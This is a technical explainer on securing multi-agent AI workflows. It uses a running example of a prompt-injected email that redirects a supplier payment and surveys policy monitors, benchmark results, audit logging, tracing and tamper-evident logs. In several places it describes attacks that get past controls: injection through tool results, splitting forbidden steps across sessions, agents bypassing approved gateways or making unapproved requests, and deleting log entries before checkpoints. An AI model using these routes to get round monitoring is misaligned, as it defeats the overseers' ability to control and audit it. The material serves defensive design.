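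A shared count has to handle simultaneous requests and lost replies. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking the remaining amount and reserving it in one indivisible step, because otherwise two drafters could both claim the last 500 dollars. If a request times out, nobody knows whether the payment system created the draft. *Agent libOS* then charges the maximum amount unless it has a better measurement. This may waste some of the budget but prevents overspending.

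### Checking the history as well as the call

Whether an enforcement point allows a request under a budget depends on what agents have already done as well as on the request itself. Several systems also base such decisions on other kinds of history.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents SEAgent, which builds a graph of users, agents, tools and databases as a task runs. The edges show how information moves between them. Developers label each tool by what it does, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. A policy specifies a path through the graph, a condition on the labels, and a response: allow, deny or ask the user.

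For Maya's workflow, a policy could deny any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool that writes data. This would block the altered draft, but also every legitimate one. If the company changed the response from "deny" to "ask", Maya could select "always allow this pattern" to stop the interruptions, and her exception would probably cover the attacker's draft too. SEAgent's policies can compare a tool's arguments with a fixed text pattern, but that isn't the same as looking up each supplier in the ledger.

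An attack on CaMeL in the same paper shows why a tool call's arguments matter. CaMeL plans its tool calls from the user's request alone, so that untrusted text can't add or reorder them. A homeowner asked it to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The message contained an attacker's ID, so CaMeL made the correct calls in the correct order but gave the attacker access. The altered account number in Maya's workflow works the same way.

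SEAgent also allows any action that no policy matches. It clears its graph at the end of each round of work, so it could lose a connection between an email in one round and a payment in the next.

### A rule for the altered draft

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that can check where an individual value came from. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as events in a graph, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. Before an agent's action takes effect, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones.

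The rules below adapt one of theirs to block a draft whose account number came from an email:

```
Tainted(e) :- EmailResult(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

MatchesLedger(a) :- Supplier(a, s), Account(a, v), LedgerAccount(s, v).

Deny(a) :- CreateDraft(a), Tainted(a), not MatchesLedger(a).
```

Suppose the invoice is from a supplier called Northgate, whose account number in the ledger ends in 2048. The attacker's ends in 7731. The monitor has these facts when the drafter makes its request:

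```
EmailResult(e1).       the mail server returns the invoice
DependsOn(e2, e1).     the mail reader writes its summary
DependsOn(e3, e2).     the orchestrator instructs the drafter
DependsOn(e4, e3).     the drafter requests the draft
CreateDraft(e4).
Supplier(e4, "Northgate").
Account(e4, "7731").
LedgerAccount("Northgate", "2048").
```

It reaches a decision as follows:

1. Event e1 is the result of reading an email, so the first rule marks it as tainted.
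2. Each later event depends on the one before it, so the second rule marks e2, e3 and e4.
3. The account number in the draft is not Northgate's number in the ledger, so the monitor cannot derive `MatchesLedger(e4)`.
4. Event e4 creates a draft, is tainted and doesn't match the ledger. The last rule therefore denies it, and the payment system never receives the request.

A genuine Northgate invoice also produces a tainted draft, but the monitor allows the draft because its account number matches the ledger. Once an email has influenced a draft, the rules block any account number that isn't in the ledger. This also stops numbers that the model made up, so a block doesn't prove that the wrong number came from the email.

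The monitor must read `LedgerAccount` from the ledger itself, not from an agent's message, and the rule must compare the number with this supplier's account. The version by Palumbo and colleagues accepts any destination on an approved list, which would let an attacker redirect Northgate's payment to another supplier on that list. New suppliers have no ledger entry, so the rule would block their drafts until somebody verified their details.

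Palumbo and colleagues compared rules on individual values with a policy that labels everything an agent has read. They used AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the results of banking, travel, messaging and office tools. All the agents below also had the user's request repeated to them after each batch of results:

| Added protection | Attacks counted as successful | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
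|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Labels on everything the agent has read | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Rules on individual values | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The two policies are about equally secure, but agents complete nearly twice as many tasks under the one that checks individual values. This is good evidence for checking values. Doing so still reduces completion of ordinary tasks by about 21 percentage points, which would be hard to justify for a low-risk task.

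Most of the remaining "successes" were attempts that FORGE had blocked and AgentDojo counted anyway. Without them, the rate for the value rules falls to 0.2%. In every success that was left, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE didn't prevent because it checks actions, not text. Similarly, if the monitor blocked the draft, the orchestrator could still tell Maya that Northgate had changed banks, and she has permission to correct the ledger herself.

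FORGE also works across agents. In a system where five agents assessed drug safety, each one was supposed to get approval before using a US government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials. With it, they made none and their answers were equally accurate, but the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59. The approval rule suits short-lived agents well because it ties each approval to a particular agent session, so a new copy can't reuse an earlier copy's approval.

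However, the policy itself can be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written rules into Datalog five times. The agent completed all 15 test runs with a handwritten version and between 10 and 15 with the translations. Most failures occurred because the translated rules blocked legitimate cancellations.

### Session budgets and forbidden combinations

*Bounded Agents* is less concerned with individual values than with what an agent does over a whole session. Muruaga gives each session a signed record of the resources, actions and kinds of data it may use, along with combinations of actions that it may not use together. At a hand-off, the sub-agent receives only the permissions that appear in both its parent's record and its own role. Forbidden combinations accumulate:

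```
allowed(child)   = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(role)
forbidden(child) = forbidden(parent) ∪ forbidden(role)
```

The session also has budgets for things like irreversible actions and potential damage. A sub-agent inherits what its parent has already used, so starting a new agent doesn't reset the count.

A company could forbid an agent from both reading confidential files and sending external email in the same session, even if the agent may do either one alone. Muruaga tested rules like this on InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attacks. With a complete list of forbidden combinations, none of the 544 data-theft attacks succeeded. Removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of them succeed. The protection therefore depends on somebody identifying every harmful combination in advance.

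Of the 510 attacks that caused harm directly, 60.4% still succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action. Maya's altered draft is an example. Muruaga explicitly leaves checking individual arguments to other tools. A ban on reading mail and drafting payments in the same session would stop the attack, but it would also block all other invoices.

Muruaga also ran AgentDojo with the attacker's tool call inserted directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The success rate of attempts to send out data or money fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the field, to zero, and that of attempts to manipulate records fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. In separate runs that measured ordinary usefulness, the task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. In banking, the field closest to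 Maya's, it fell by 10.0 and 18.8 points.

The same paper includes a simplified simulation of SEAgent's approach, which let through 1.7% of InjecAgent's data-theft attacks and 59.2% of its direct attacks. The simulation leaves out SEAgent's full graph, so it is a poor basis for ranking the two systems. The results suggest that neither approach does much to stop a single permitted action with a harmful argument.

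*Bounded Agents* keeps a separate history for each session, so an attacker can get around the ban on a forbidden combination by splitting the steps between two sessions. Maya's four agents would therefore have to share one session record. The monitor would also have to handle their requests one at a time, because otherwise two agents could each complete half of a forbidden combination at the same moment.

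### Where enforcement points can sit

These checks are useful only if agents can't avoid them. A written instruction such as "always ask before deleting" doesn't qualify as an enforcement point, because the model may ignore it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products often accept such rules in text files that are cheap to write but depend on the model's own compliance. An enforcement point outside the model can sit in four places:

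| Place | What it can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework (the software that runs the agents) | Messages, tool calls and which agent started which | Code that reaches a service without going through the framework |
| Gateway between agents and tools | Calls from many agents, with shared budgets and history | Any direct connection to a service, and the origin of values that the framework doesn't report |
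| Service, such as the payment system | The exact record about to change, whichever route the request took | Activity in other services, and the reason for the request |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections | Harmful content sent over a permitted connection |

FORGE runs mainly in the framework and also intercepts common web libraries. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it misses code that opens a network connection by other means. An agent can similarly bypass a gateway if it has its own password for the service behind it. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that keep such credentials with an intermediary, so an agent that bypasses the intermediary has no credentials to give the service. Operating-system rules can also block the direct connection.

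How a rule is written matters as much as where it is enforced. A list of forbidden commands fails if another command has the same effect, so a list of permitted ones is usually safer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published on GitHub by developers. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Rashidi adds that every enforcement mechanism in the review relies on the policy author being honest, and none addresses mistakes in the policy.

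Checks can also fail because of their timing. Rashidi describes a flaw in older versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Similarly, if a payment system checks the account number only when a payment draft is created, someone could change the number before the payment is released. The system should therefore check it again when Maya releases the payment.

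For Maya's company, the ledger comparison belongs in the payment system, where it still applies if a request bypasses the agents' software. Shared budgets and rules about combinations belong in a gateway, because no single service has the necessary history. The framework must supply that history because it is the only one of the four that observes the messages between agents.

Muruaga's gateway also blocks any action it can't record. If the gateway can't reach its record store, the payment drafter can't create a draft, even with a valid token and the right account number. A logging outage would therefore stop Maya's work, but every draft that entered the payment system through the gateway would have a record.

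## What must be logged to reconstruct a delegation chain

Suppose Maya's company has not yet added the ledger comparison, and the payment drafter creates the Northgate draft with the attacker's account number. Maya notices the number the next morning and reports it. All four agents stopped running the day before, so the security team has to work from the logs.

### The minimum record

An investigator starts with draft D-1182 and has to find out who requested it, which agent instance created it, what permission that instance used and where the account number came from. Each question calls for particular fields:

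| Question | Fields | For this draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who requested the work? | Original principal, task identifier | Maya, task r614 |
| Which instance acted, and what started it? | Instance and parent identifiers | Drafter 8f21, orchestrator 3c07 |
| What permission did it use? | Token identifier, policy decision | Token c09a, allowed |
| What did it try to do? | Tool, arguments | Create a draft for Northgate, account ending 7731 |
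| What prompted it? | Input sources | Email m77 |
| What was the effect? | Result, identifier of the changed record | Draft D-1182 created |
| When? | Time | 10:03:41 |

The gateway should record the calls it blocks as well as the ones it allows. A blocked call never reaches the payment system, so the gateway's entry may be the only record of the attempt. Each entry should include the policy version used for the decision, because administrators may change the rules before anyone investigates. The result needs its own field because a request can time out after the gateway allows it, so the decision alone doesn't show whether a draft exists.

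Input sources are the hardest field to fill. The framework can record every message an agent read, but not which one the model relied on. If an agent copied a value exactly, as with the account number, an investigator can search the messages for it. The search fails if agents reworded the information, as they did with the note about the Titan project.

### Joining five log entries

No single system in Maya's workflow has all these fields. The entries below come from five systems, including the login service (the company's identity provider). The payment system is older and doesn't log who made a request.

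```
1 Mail system     10:00:32  task=r614 actor=mail-reader/5d90
                            read=m75,m76,m77
2 Orchestrator    10:03:10  task=r614 self=orchestrator/3c07
                            start=payment-drafter/8f21
3 Login service   10:03:10  user=maya actor=payment-drafter/8f21
                            token=c09a scope=drafts.create
4 Gateway         10:03:41  token=c09a call=k5 tool=create_draft
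                            supplier=Northgate account=7731
                            decision=allow
5 Payment system  10:03:41  call=k5 draft=D-1182 result=created
```

The investigator works backwards:

1. Draft D-1182 appears in entry 5, which also contains call k5.
2. Entry 4 has the same call. The gateway allowed a draft to the account ending 7731, and the caller used token c09a.
3. In entry 3, the login service issued c09a to drafter 8f21, acting for Maya.
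4. In entry 2, orchestrator 3c07 started 8f21 as part of task r614.
5. In entry 1, a mail reader working on r614 read three emails. The investigator opens them and finds the number 7731 in m77.

The first four steps reconstruct the delegation chain. The fifth shows only that an agent in the same task read the email. Proving that the number passed from the mail reader to the drafter would also require the orchestrator to log which messages went into the drafter's instructions.

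Timestamps could not have put these entries in order, because entries 2 and 3 have the same time, as do entries 4 and 5, and the clocks on five systems rarely agree exactly.

If entry 4 lacked `token=c09a`, the chain would break between the gateway and the login service. The investigator would still know that somebody created a draft to the wrong account and that Maya's authority reached drafter 8f21, but only the time would connect the two. If the company's 200 daily runs are spread over eight hours and each drafter's token lasts five minutes, an average of 200 × 5 / 480 ≈ 2.1 other drafters' tokens would also be valid at 10:03:41. Birth and end records would narrow the choice, because each drafter runs for only forty seconds. But the investigator would then have to assume that nobody used a token after its agent had stopped, which the investigation needs to check.

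The call identifier is also necessary. The drafter created three drafts with the same token, so if the payment system logged the token instead of the call identifier, entry 5 would match three gateway entries.

### Traces and spans

Software developers have dealt with a similar joining problem for years, mainly to find out why a request was slow. A *trace* is the linked records of all steps belonging to one task. Each step is a *span*, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that caused it. Maya's task would produce a trace like this, with some tool calls left out:

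```
invoke_agent orchestrator/3c07           10:00:00 to 10:04:20
  invoke_agent mail-reader/5d90          10:00:10 to 10:01:20
    execute_tool read_mailbox
  invoke_agent ledger-reader/b66a        10:01:25 to 10:02:55
    execute_tool query_ledger
  invoke_agent payment-drafter/8f21      10:03:10 to 10:03:50
    execute_tool create_draft
```

For the spans to join up, each program has to tell the next one which trace it belongs to. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a request header for this:

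```
traceparent: 00-7be19c04d2a84f6e8b35c7f01a9d6e42-c41f0a9be2d73358-01
```

The header contains a version number, then a long value that identifies the whole trace and a shorter one that identifies the caller's span. A program that receives the header records the caller's span as the parent of its own, then sends the same trace identifier onwards with its own span identifier. If all five systems logged the trace identifier, one search would find all five entries. The trace identifier could also help operators of MCP servers, who lost a way to connect requests when the protocol dropped its session identifier.

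The final `01` means that the caller may have recorded the trace. Companies often keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to find slow requests but not to investigate a particular payment. A company that kept 5% of its traces would probably not have Maya's. Records of delegations and tool calls therefore need to be exempt from sampling.

The trace header is unsigned, so a compromised agent could omit it or copy another task's identifier. A service may also ignore the incoming header and start a new trace, as the bank might do with requests from outside. The `txn` value in a transaction token is harder to fake because the token is signed. An investigator can use the trace identifier to find records, but should check them against the token and instance identifiers.

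Like the delegation graph, a trace tree does not record that text moved from the mail reader to the payment drafter. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises traces and other monitoring data, lets developers add links between spans that are not parent and child. The framework could use such a link to connect the drafter to the mail reader's summary.

Older systems can be traced without being rewritten. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of a tool that monitors Linux programs without changes to their source code. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News*, the tool can now add trace identifiers to the logs that services already write. If Maya's payment system runs on Linux, the tool could add the missing link to its short log entry.

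### What OpenTelemetry records about agents

Programs also need to use the same names for the same facts. OpenTelemetry publishes such names, called *semantic conventions*, including a set for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. The software company Honeycomb advises developers to have the calling agent record the invocation. This makes the hand-off explicit and leaves a record even if the sub-agent crashes before reporting anything.

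OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of field names, covers the minimum record unevenly:

| Needed | Closest OpenTelemetry field | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Trace identifier, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | One conversation can contain several tasks |
| Instance | `gen_ai.agent.id` | May identify the design instead of the running copy |
| Parent | Parent span | Only one parent |
| Original principal | None in this list | |
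| Token identifier | None | |
| Policy decision | None | |
| Tool and arguments | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Arguments are sensitive, so recording them is optional |
| Input sources | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Not linked to individual values in the output |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Also optional |
| Time | Start and end of the span | |

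Several fields do have "token" in their names, but they count the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not credentials.

Every agent span must include the type of operation and the model provider, but the agent's identifier is required only "if applicable" and may be left empty. Two payment-drafting agents could therefore produce valid spans that an investigator cannot tell apart.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* attributes these gaps to the spec's intended audience. A developer can find out which version of an agent failed, but an auditor can't find out who authorized the agent and within what limits. The field names support this explanation. General-purpose user fields elsewhere in OpenTelemetry could hold Maya's name, but that wouldn't record that she delegated anything.

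The conventions are also unfinished. Version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). As of 21 August, the new repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026). The table reflects the list OpenTelemetry published at the time of the move, and later versions may fill some of the gaps.

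Maya's company does not have to wait, because OpenTelemetry allows custom fields. It could add the original principal, the token identifier and the policy decision to every tool-call span under its own field names. Its investigators could then search these fields, but the bank's software would not recognise the names.

### Where to record from

The five entries come from different vantage points, and each could record only part of what happened. For the altered draft, the division looks like this:

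| Vantage point | What it can record | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The email summary, the orchestrator's instructions and the drafter's request | Whether code avoided the framework, or whether the payment system created the draft |
| Tool gateway | The call, its arguments and the policy decision | Where the account number came from |
| Identity provider | Which instance received which token, and for whom | What the instance did with the token |
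| Operating system | That the drafter's process connected to the payment system | What the connection was for, unless it also reads the traffic |

The framework's log is the most detailed but the least independent, because an attacker who takes control of the process in which the agents run may be able to stop or falsify it. The gateway and the identity provider run separately, so investigators can use their logs to detect false entries in the framework's.

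An empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, according to an OpenTelemetry post from November 2026. The birth and end records help distinguish the two. If the host recorded that a drafter ran for forty seconds but the framework has no spans for it, something is wrong with the logging.

In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney of Datadog, which sells monitoring software, report that application logs could capture an agent's final call to another system without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it. They also found agents that bypassed the approved gateway and contacted model providers directly, so an inventory based on the gateway's traffic would have missed those agents.

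Levine and colleagues recommend recording three identities for each action: the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the principal that the receiving service authenticated. The third can differ from the other two, for example when a gateway replaces the agent's token with a shared API key.

They also advise recording which software components each agent depends on. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from applications to model providers. A company that recorded only its models could not have used that record to identify the exposed agents.

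The account recommends the kind of monitoring that Datadog sells, and gives no figures for how often the agents caused problems or how many of them the monitoring caught. But its main observation is easy to believe because it follows from where application logs are written. Entry 5 in Maya's case has this defect.

### Stated intent and actual effect

A log of what a model read and wrote can be accurate and still omit the harm. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious add-on for Claude Code that Datadog's researchers reproduced in a controlled test. The add-on ran a command that sent a credential to an attacker before the model received any text. The model then refused to use the add-on, so its log would contain a refusal even though the attacker already had the credential.

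The reverse problem occurs in system logs. An operating system can record that a program wrote to a file, but not whether a user wanted it to. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, call this the semantic gap and try to close it by recording both sides from outside the agent. Their system uses eBPF, a way to run small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It works in five steps:

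1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encryption libraries such as OpenSSL use to send and receive data. It captures the model's prompts and responses before encryption or after decryption.
2. Another records when processes start programs, open files or make network connections.
3. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events that come from the agent's process and any processes descended from it.
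4. AgentSight links each model response to later actions. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action followed within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the response contained the same file name, address or command.
5. A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task.

This requires no changes to the agent's code, and an agent can't avoid it by starting another program.

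In one test, a coding agent assigned to build a project followed instructions hidden on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the sequence a high-confidence attack score. In another test, AgentSight monitored six coding agents working together and found them delaying each other by locking files. These are demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate.

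They measured the cost by running Claude Code three times on each of three tasks, with and without AgentSight:

| Task | Without | With | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%, which the paper summarises as less than 3%, although two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. The figures are only a rough guide because they come from three runs each and the model's response time varies. An overhead of this size would still add at most a few seconds to Maya's workflow.

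The linking step is less certain than Zheng and colleagues suggest when they write that it can "definitively establish" causes. It relies on timing and matching text, which can suggest a cause but not prove it. If Maya's four agents shared one process, AgentSight could not separate them by process, and the timing check might not distinguish two agents working in the same half-second.

AgentSight would also be poorly suited to detecting the altered draft. The drafter's model generated a request for a payment to the account ending 7731, and the payment system created one, so the agent's stated intent matches its effect. Drafting a payment also fits the task. The agent's intent differs from Maya's, but no vantage point can record that difference directly, so the ledger is the closest available evidence.

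### What the surveys find

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, 16 of which concern how to create logs. The systems in these studies record individual model and tool calls well, but interactions between agents less consistently. The review describes only three systems that record information about permissions, such as who delegated what. Most of the systems build logging into the agent's own software, a smaller number observe the agent from outside, and few do both.

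These gaps match the weak points in Maya's chain. Existing systems are least likely to produce entries 2 and 3, which record the delegation.

Wang and colleagues also warn that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that nobody recorded. Some tools still try, such as Watson, which reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. This could help a developer find a bug, but an investigator would have to label the result as an inference, since the agent never produced it. Converting logs to a common format can also hide differences in meaning. Two frameworks may both have a "delegation" event, but one might use it for starting a new agent and the other for sending a message to an existing one.

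A second review, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers *provenance*, the record of where something came from and what affected it. The review examines 71 works and distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. In Maya's case, the attacker's email influenced the account number, but no trustworthy source supports that number. The ledger lookup in the previous section's rule checks for such support.

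This review finds that few systems record detailed provenance and use it for more than one purpose, such as both preventing and investigating misuse. Few works report any protection against tampering with the trace. None of the test collections in the review's catalogue covers a complete chain from input to effect, so there is no standard way to measure how well a logging system would reconstruct Maya's chain. The review selected works by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed relevant systems. Seventeen of the 71 works were preprints, concentrated in the areas closest to security monitoring.

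### A single graph for auditors

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting everything into one structure, called Agent-BOM (agent bill of materials). It extends the idea of a *provenance graph*, which shows which inputs, agents and actions led to which outputs, with two layers. The static layer contains what exists before a task starts, such as models, tools and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Edges connect the layers, and labels record facts such as a node's source and whether an action was authorized.

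An auditor asks six questions of the graph: where a risk entered, how it developed, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, why it triggered a dangerous action, and what harm it caused. For the altered draft, an audit would proceed in four stages:

1. Start at draft D-1182.
2. Trace backwards through the drafter, the orchestrator and the mail reader to email m77.
3. Trace forwards from m77 to find any other drafts, summaries or stored memories it influenced.
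4. Check the labels along the path. The email is untrusted, and nobody confirmed the new account number.

The third stage improves on the five log entries, which trace back from one draft but don't show what else the email affected. The question about persistence is also useful when agents are short-lived, because text saved to shared memory can outlast the agent that wrote it and influence another agent weeks later.

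Li and colleagues rated nine existing kinds of record against the six questions. They found that ordinary logs give limited support, while traces give partial support for all six. Only Agent-BOM was rated as giving full support for all six, but its designers chose the questions and gave the ratings. They also built it into OpenClaw, a system for running agents, and reconstructed the attack chains in four scenarios. This is evidence that the method can work, but four scenarios are too few to show how often it would fail.

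The graph also depends on its logs. If the gateway doesn't record token c09a, the graph will lack the same connection that the investigator lacked. Nodes for goals and reasoning need particular care, because a model's account of its reasoning may not describe what actually caused its actions. Most companies would do better to start with the shared identifiers, because they can build a graph from them later.

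### How much content to keep

The minimum record contains identifiers and a few arguments. A company could also keep every prompt, email, model response and tool result. This would make the fifth step in Maya's reconstruction much stronger, because the investigator could read the mail reader's summary and the orchestrator's instructions and follow the number 7731 from one to the next. The company would also still have a copy of the attacker's email if it had disappeared from the mailbox.

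Logging full content can expose personal data and credentials. OpenTelemetry warns that input and output messages are likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* says the project's tools record full prompts and tool results only when someone turns this on. Levine and colleagues found email addresses and other personal information in the traces of Datadog's own agents. Tool arguments can also include passwords and access tokens.

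A full log also gives people a new way to reach restricted data. An engineer without permission to open the invoices mailbox could read the same invoices in the monitoring system. Software that reads the log is also exposed, because the stored prompt would contain the attacker's line and a language model that reviews the log, like the one in AgentSight, would read it. Levine and colleagues point out that stored text could influence the score such a reviewer gives, though their reviewing agents could not call tools or act for a user.

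Storage is a smaller problem. Maya's company runs 73,000 of these workflows a year, and if each produces 30 minimum records of one kilobyte, they would take up roughly 2.2 gigabytes. Logging full content takes more space because an agent typically sends its instructions and the conversation so far with every model call. At 20 calls per workflow and 80 kilobytes per call, that comes to about 117 gigabytes a year. In Datadog's customer data, standing instructions made up 69% of the text that models received. If the same share applied here, storing each version of the instructions once, and only its fingerprint after that, would cut the total to about 36 gigabytes. Searchable storage costs more than ordinary disk space, but these amounts are manageable.

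Fingerprints can replace other content too. A fingerprint of email m77 would let an investigator confirm that a saved copy is the one the mail reader opened, without putting the text in the log. If every copy is gone, the investigator can't recover the email from the fingerprint. Fingerprints also don't hide short values well, because someone could calculate the fingerprints of all 100 million eight-digit account numbers and look for a match. A fingerprint that requires a secret key, such as an HMAC, prevents this as long as the key stays out of the log.

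Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey that logging systems could record more detail when they detect suspicious behaviour. This would reduce the private data stored, but it suits long-running agents better than a payment drafter that stops after forty seconds, because the drafter would have finished before an alert could trigger the extra logging.

Storing full content for a short time avoids this. The company could keep the minimum record of every action for as long as its audits require, with the supplier, amount and account number in full, because a payments investigator needs these most. It could keep encrypted prompts and messages for perhaps 30 days, remove known credentials before storing them, and require a second person's approval to open them. An alert or a report like Maya's would stop the deletion for that task. The right period depends on how quickly the company usually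 discovers a wrong payment. If suppliers normally complain about missing payments after 45 days, a 30-day store would have deleted the relevant content before the investigation begins.

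## Which records can serve as evidence

Suppose the payment drafter also asked an account-checking agent at the bank whether account 7731 belonged to Northgate, and the company's log contains the answer "yes". The bank denies that its agent gave this answer. The company wrote the log itself, so the bank has little reason to believe it.

### Four properties of a record

An entry in a log may exist, be unaltered, belong to a complete log, and be impossible for its author to deny. Each of these can hold without the next:

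| Property | What it establishes | How the next property could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The record exists | The log has an entry for draft D-1182 | An administrator changed the account number in it from 7731 to 2048 |
| It is unaltered | The entry is the same as when the gateway wrote it | The drafter also created a fourth draft, which never reached the log |
| The log is complete | Every draft and every answer has an entry | The company and the bank protect the log with one shared HMAC key, so either could have written the bank's answer |
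| Its author can't deny it | Only the bank's private key could have signed the answer | |

A record with all four properties can still be false. The bank's agent may have answered "yes" and been wrong.

Financial auditors already treat whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded as separate questions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to statements such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone reads the records, the parties have to agree on the policy version, the actions and dates it covers, which records would settle the question, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding. The verdict is then supported, contradicted or undecidable. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses, but it doesn't specify which records settle a given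 claim.

In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway recorded four. Zhao proves that a log written only by the agent and its operator can never support a claim about all of the agent's actions, because the agent could have done something forbidden and left it out, and the log would look the same. Contradicting such a claim takes only one authenticated action and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

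The same example bears on NIST's question about authorizations that a person can't later deny. The agent's chat window recorded that a user confirmed an email, but the authorization server had no approval for it. If Maya's assistant recorded that she confirmed the new account number, she could reasonably object that the assistant wrote that entry. An approval held by the login service that included the supplier and account number would be much harder to dispute, though it wouldn't prove that she understood what she was approving.

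### Hash chains and witnesses

A *hash chain* makes changes to a log detectable because each entry's fingerprint, calculated with a hash function H, also depends on the fingerprint before it. The gateway's entries for the payment drafter might look like this:

```
h1 = H(start, "draft D-1180, account 3315")
h2 = H(h1,    "draft D-1181, account 6094")
h3 = H(h2,    "draft D-1182, account 7731")
```

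If somebody changes the account number in the second entry, the result depends on what else they change:

- If they change only the text, it no longer matches h2.
- If they also replace h2, the third entry fails, because h3 depends on the old h2.
- If they recalculate both h2 and h3, the whole chain is valid again. Only a person who kept a copy of the old h3 can detect the change.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, keeps a hash chain like this and reports the first break it finds. It also lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage, because a privileged user could rewrite the entire table without leaving evidence in the database.

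Removing the newest entry takes even less work. If somebody deletes the third entry along with h3, the first two still form a valid chain, and the record of the draft to the attacker's account is gone. Signing each entry separately doesn't help, since the two remaining signatures are genuine.

The remedy is to give an outside party, called a *witness*, regular *checkpoints*, which are signed statements of the log's entry count and latest hash. Once a witness has a checkpoint for three entries ending in h3, the company can't pass off a two-entry log as the whole record. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* sets the standard that such schemes try to meet: an untrusted logger must be able to prove that an entry is still present and that today's log is consistent with earlier versions.

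Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, describes what the witness does:

1. The company sends a signed checkpoint, the size and hash of the previous one, and a proof that the log has only grown since then.
2. The witness checks the proof. It also checks that the "previous" checkpoint is the last one it accepted for this log.
3. If both checks pass, the witness signs the checkpoint. If either fails, it has to refuse, and must treat the failure as evidence that someone changed the log.

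The witness receives only hashes, so supplier names and account numbers stay inside the company. If a service timestamps checkpoints without comparing each one with the last, the timestamps show when the checkpoints existed but not that they belong to one continuous history.

Entries added since the last witnessed checkpoint have no outside protection, and a short-lived agent may start and finish between checkpoints. If the gateway sends a checkpoint every five minutes, the chance that none falls within the drafter's forty-second run is 260/300, or about 87%. In that case, an intruder who controlled the gateway could delete every entry about the drafter before the next checkpoint. The gateway could instead send a checkpoint whenever the host writes an agent's end record, which would add about 800 checkpoints a day.

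A company could also keep two versions of its log and show one to the bank and the other to an auditor. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) points out that neither could detect this without learning which checkpoints the other had received. If the bank and the auditor both require signatures from the same independent witness, the company can't get both versions signed unless the witness colludes.

A witnessed log, which Mih describes as complete, is complete only for the entries that somebody put into it, and it can't rule out a second, unlogged history. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors an agent's log to a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal for the same reason. The entries in a witnessed log can also be false.

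### Signing outputs and hand-offs

The dispute with the bank raises two questions. Did the bank's agent release the answer "yes", and did the company give it this task? Liu and Yu (August 2026) propose a separate kind of evidence for each in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. They call the service that hosts an agent and controls its signing key a *deployer*. Here the company and the bank are both deployers.

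For the first question, the bank's *runtime*, the software that runs its agent, signs each output. Unlike workload attestation, which checks what program is running, this *output attestation* records what the program released:

1. The bank's agent produces its answer.
2. The runtime calculates a hash of the answer before sending it.
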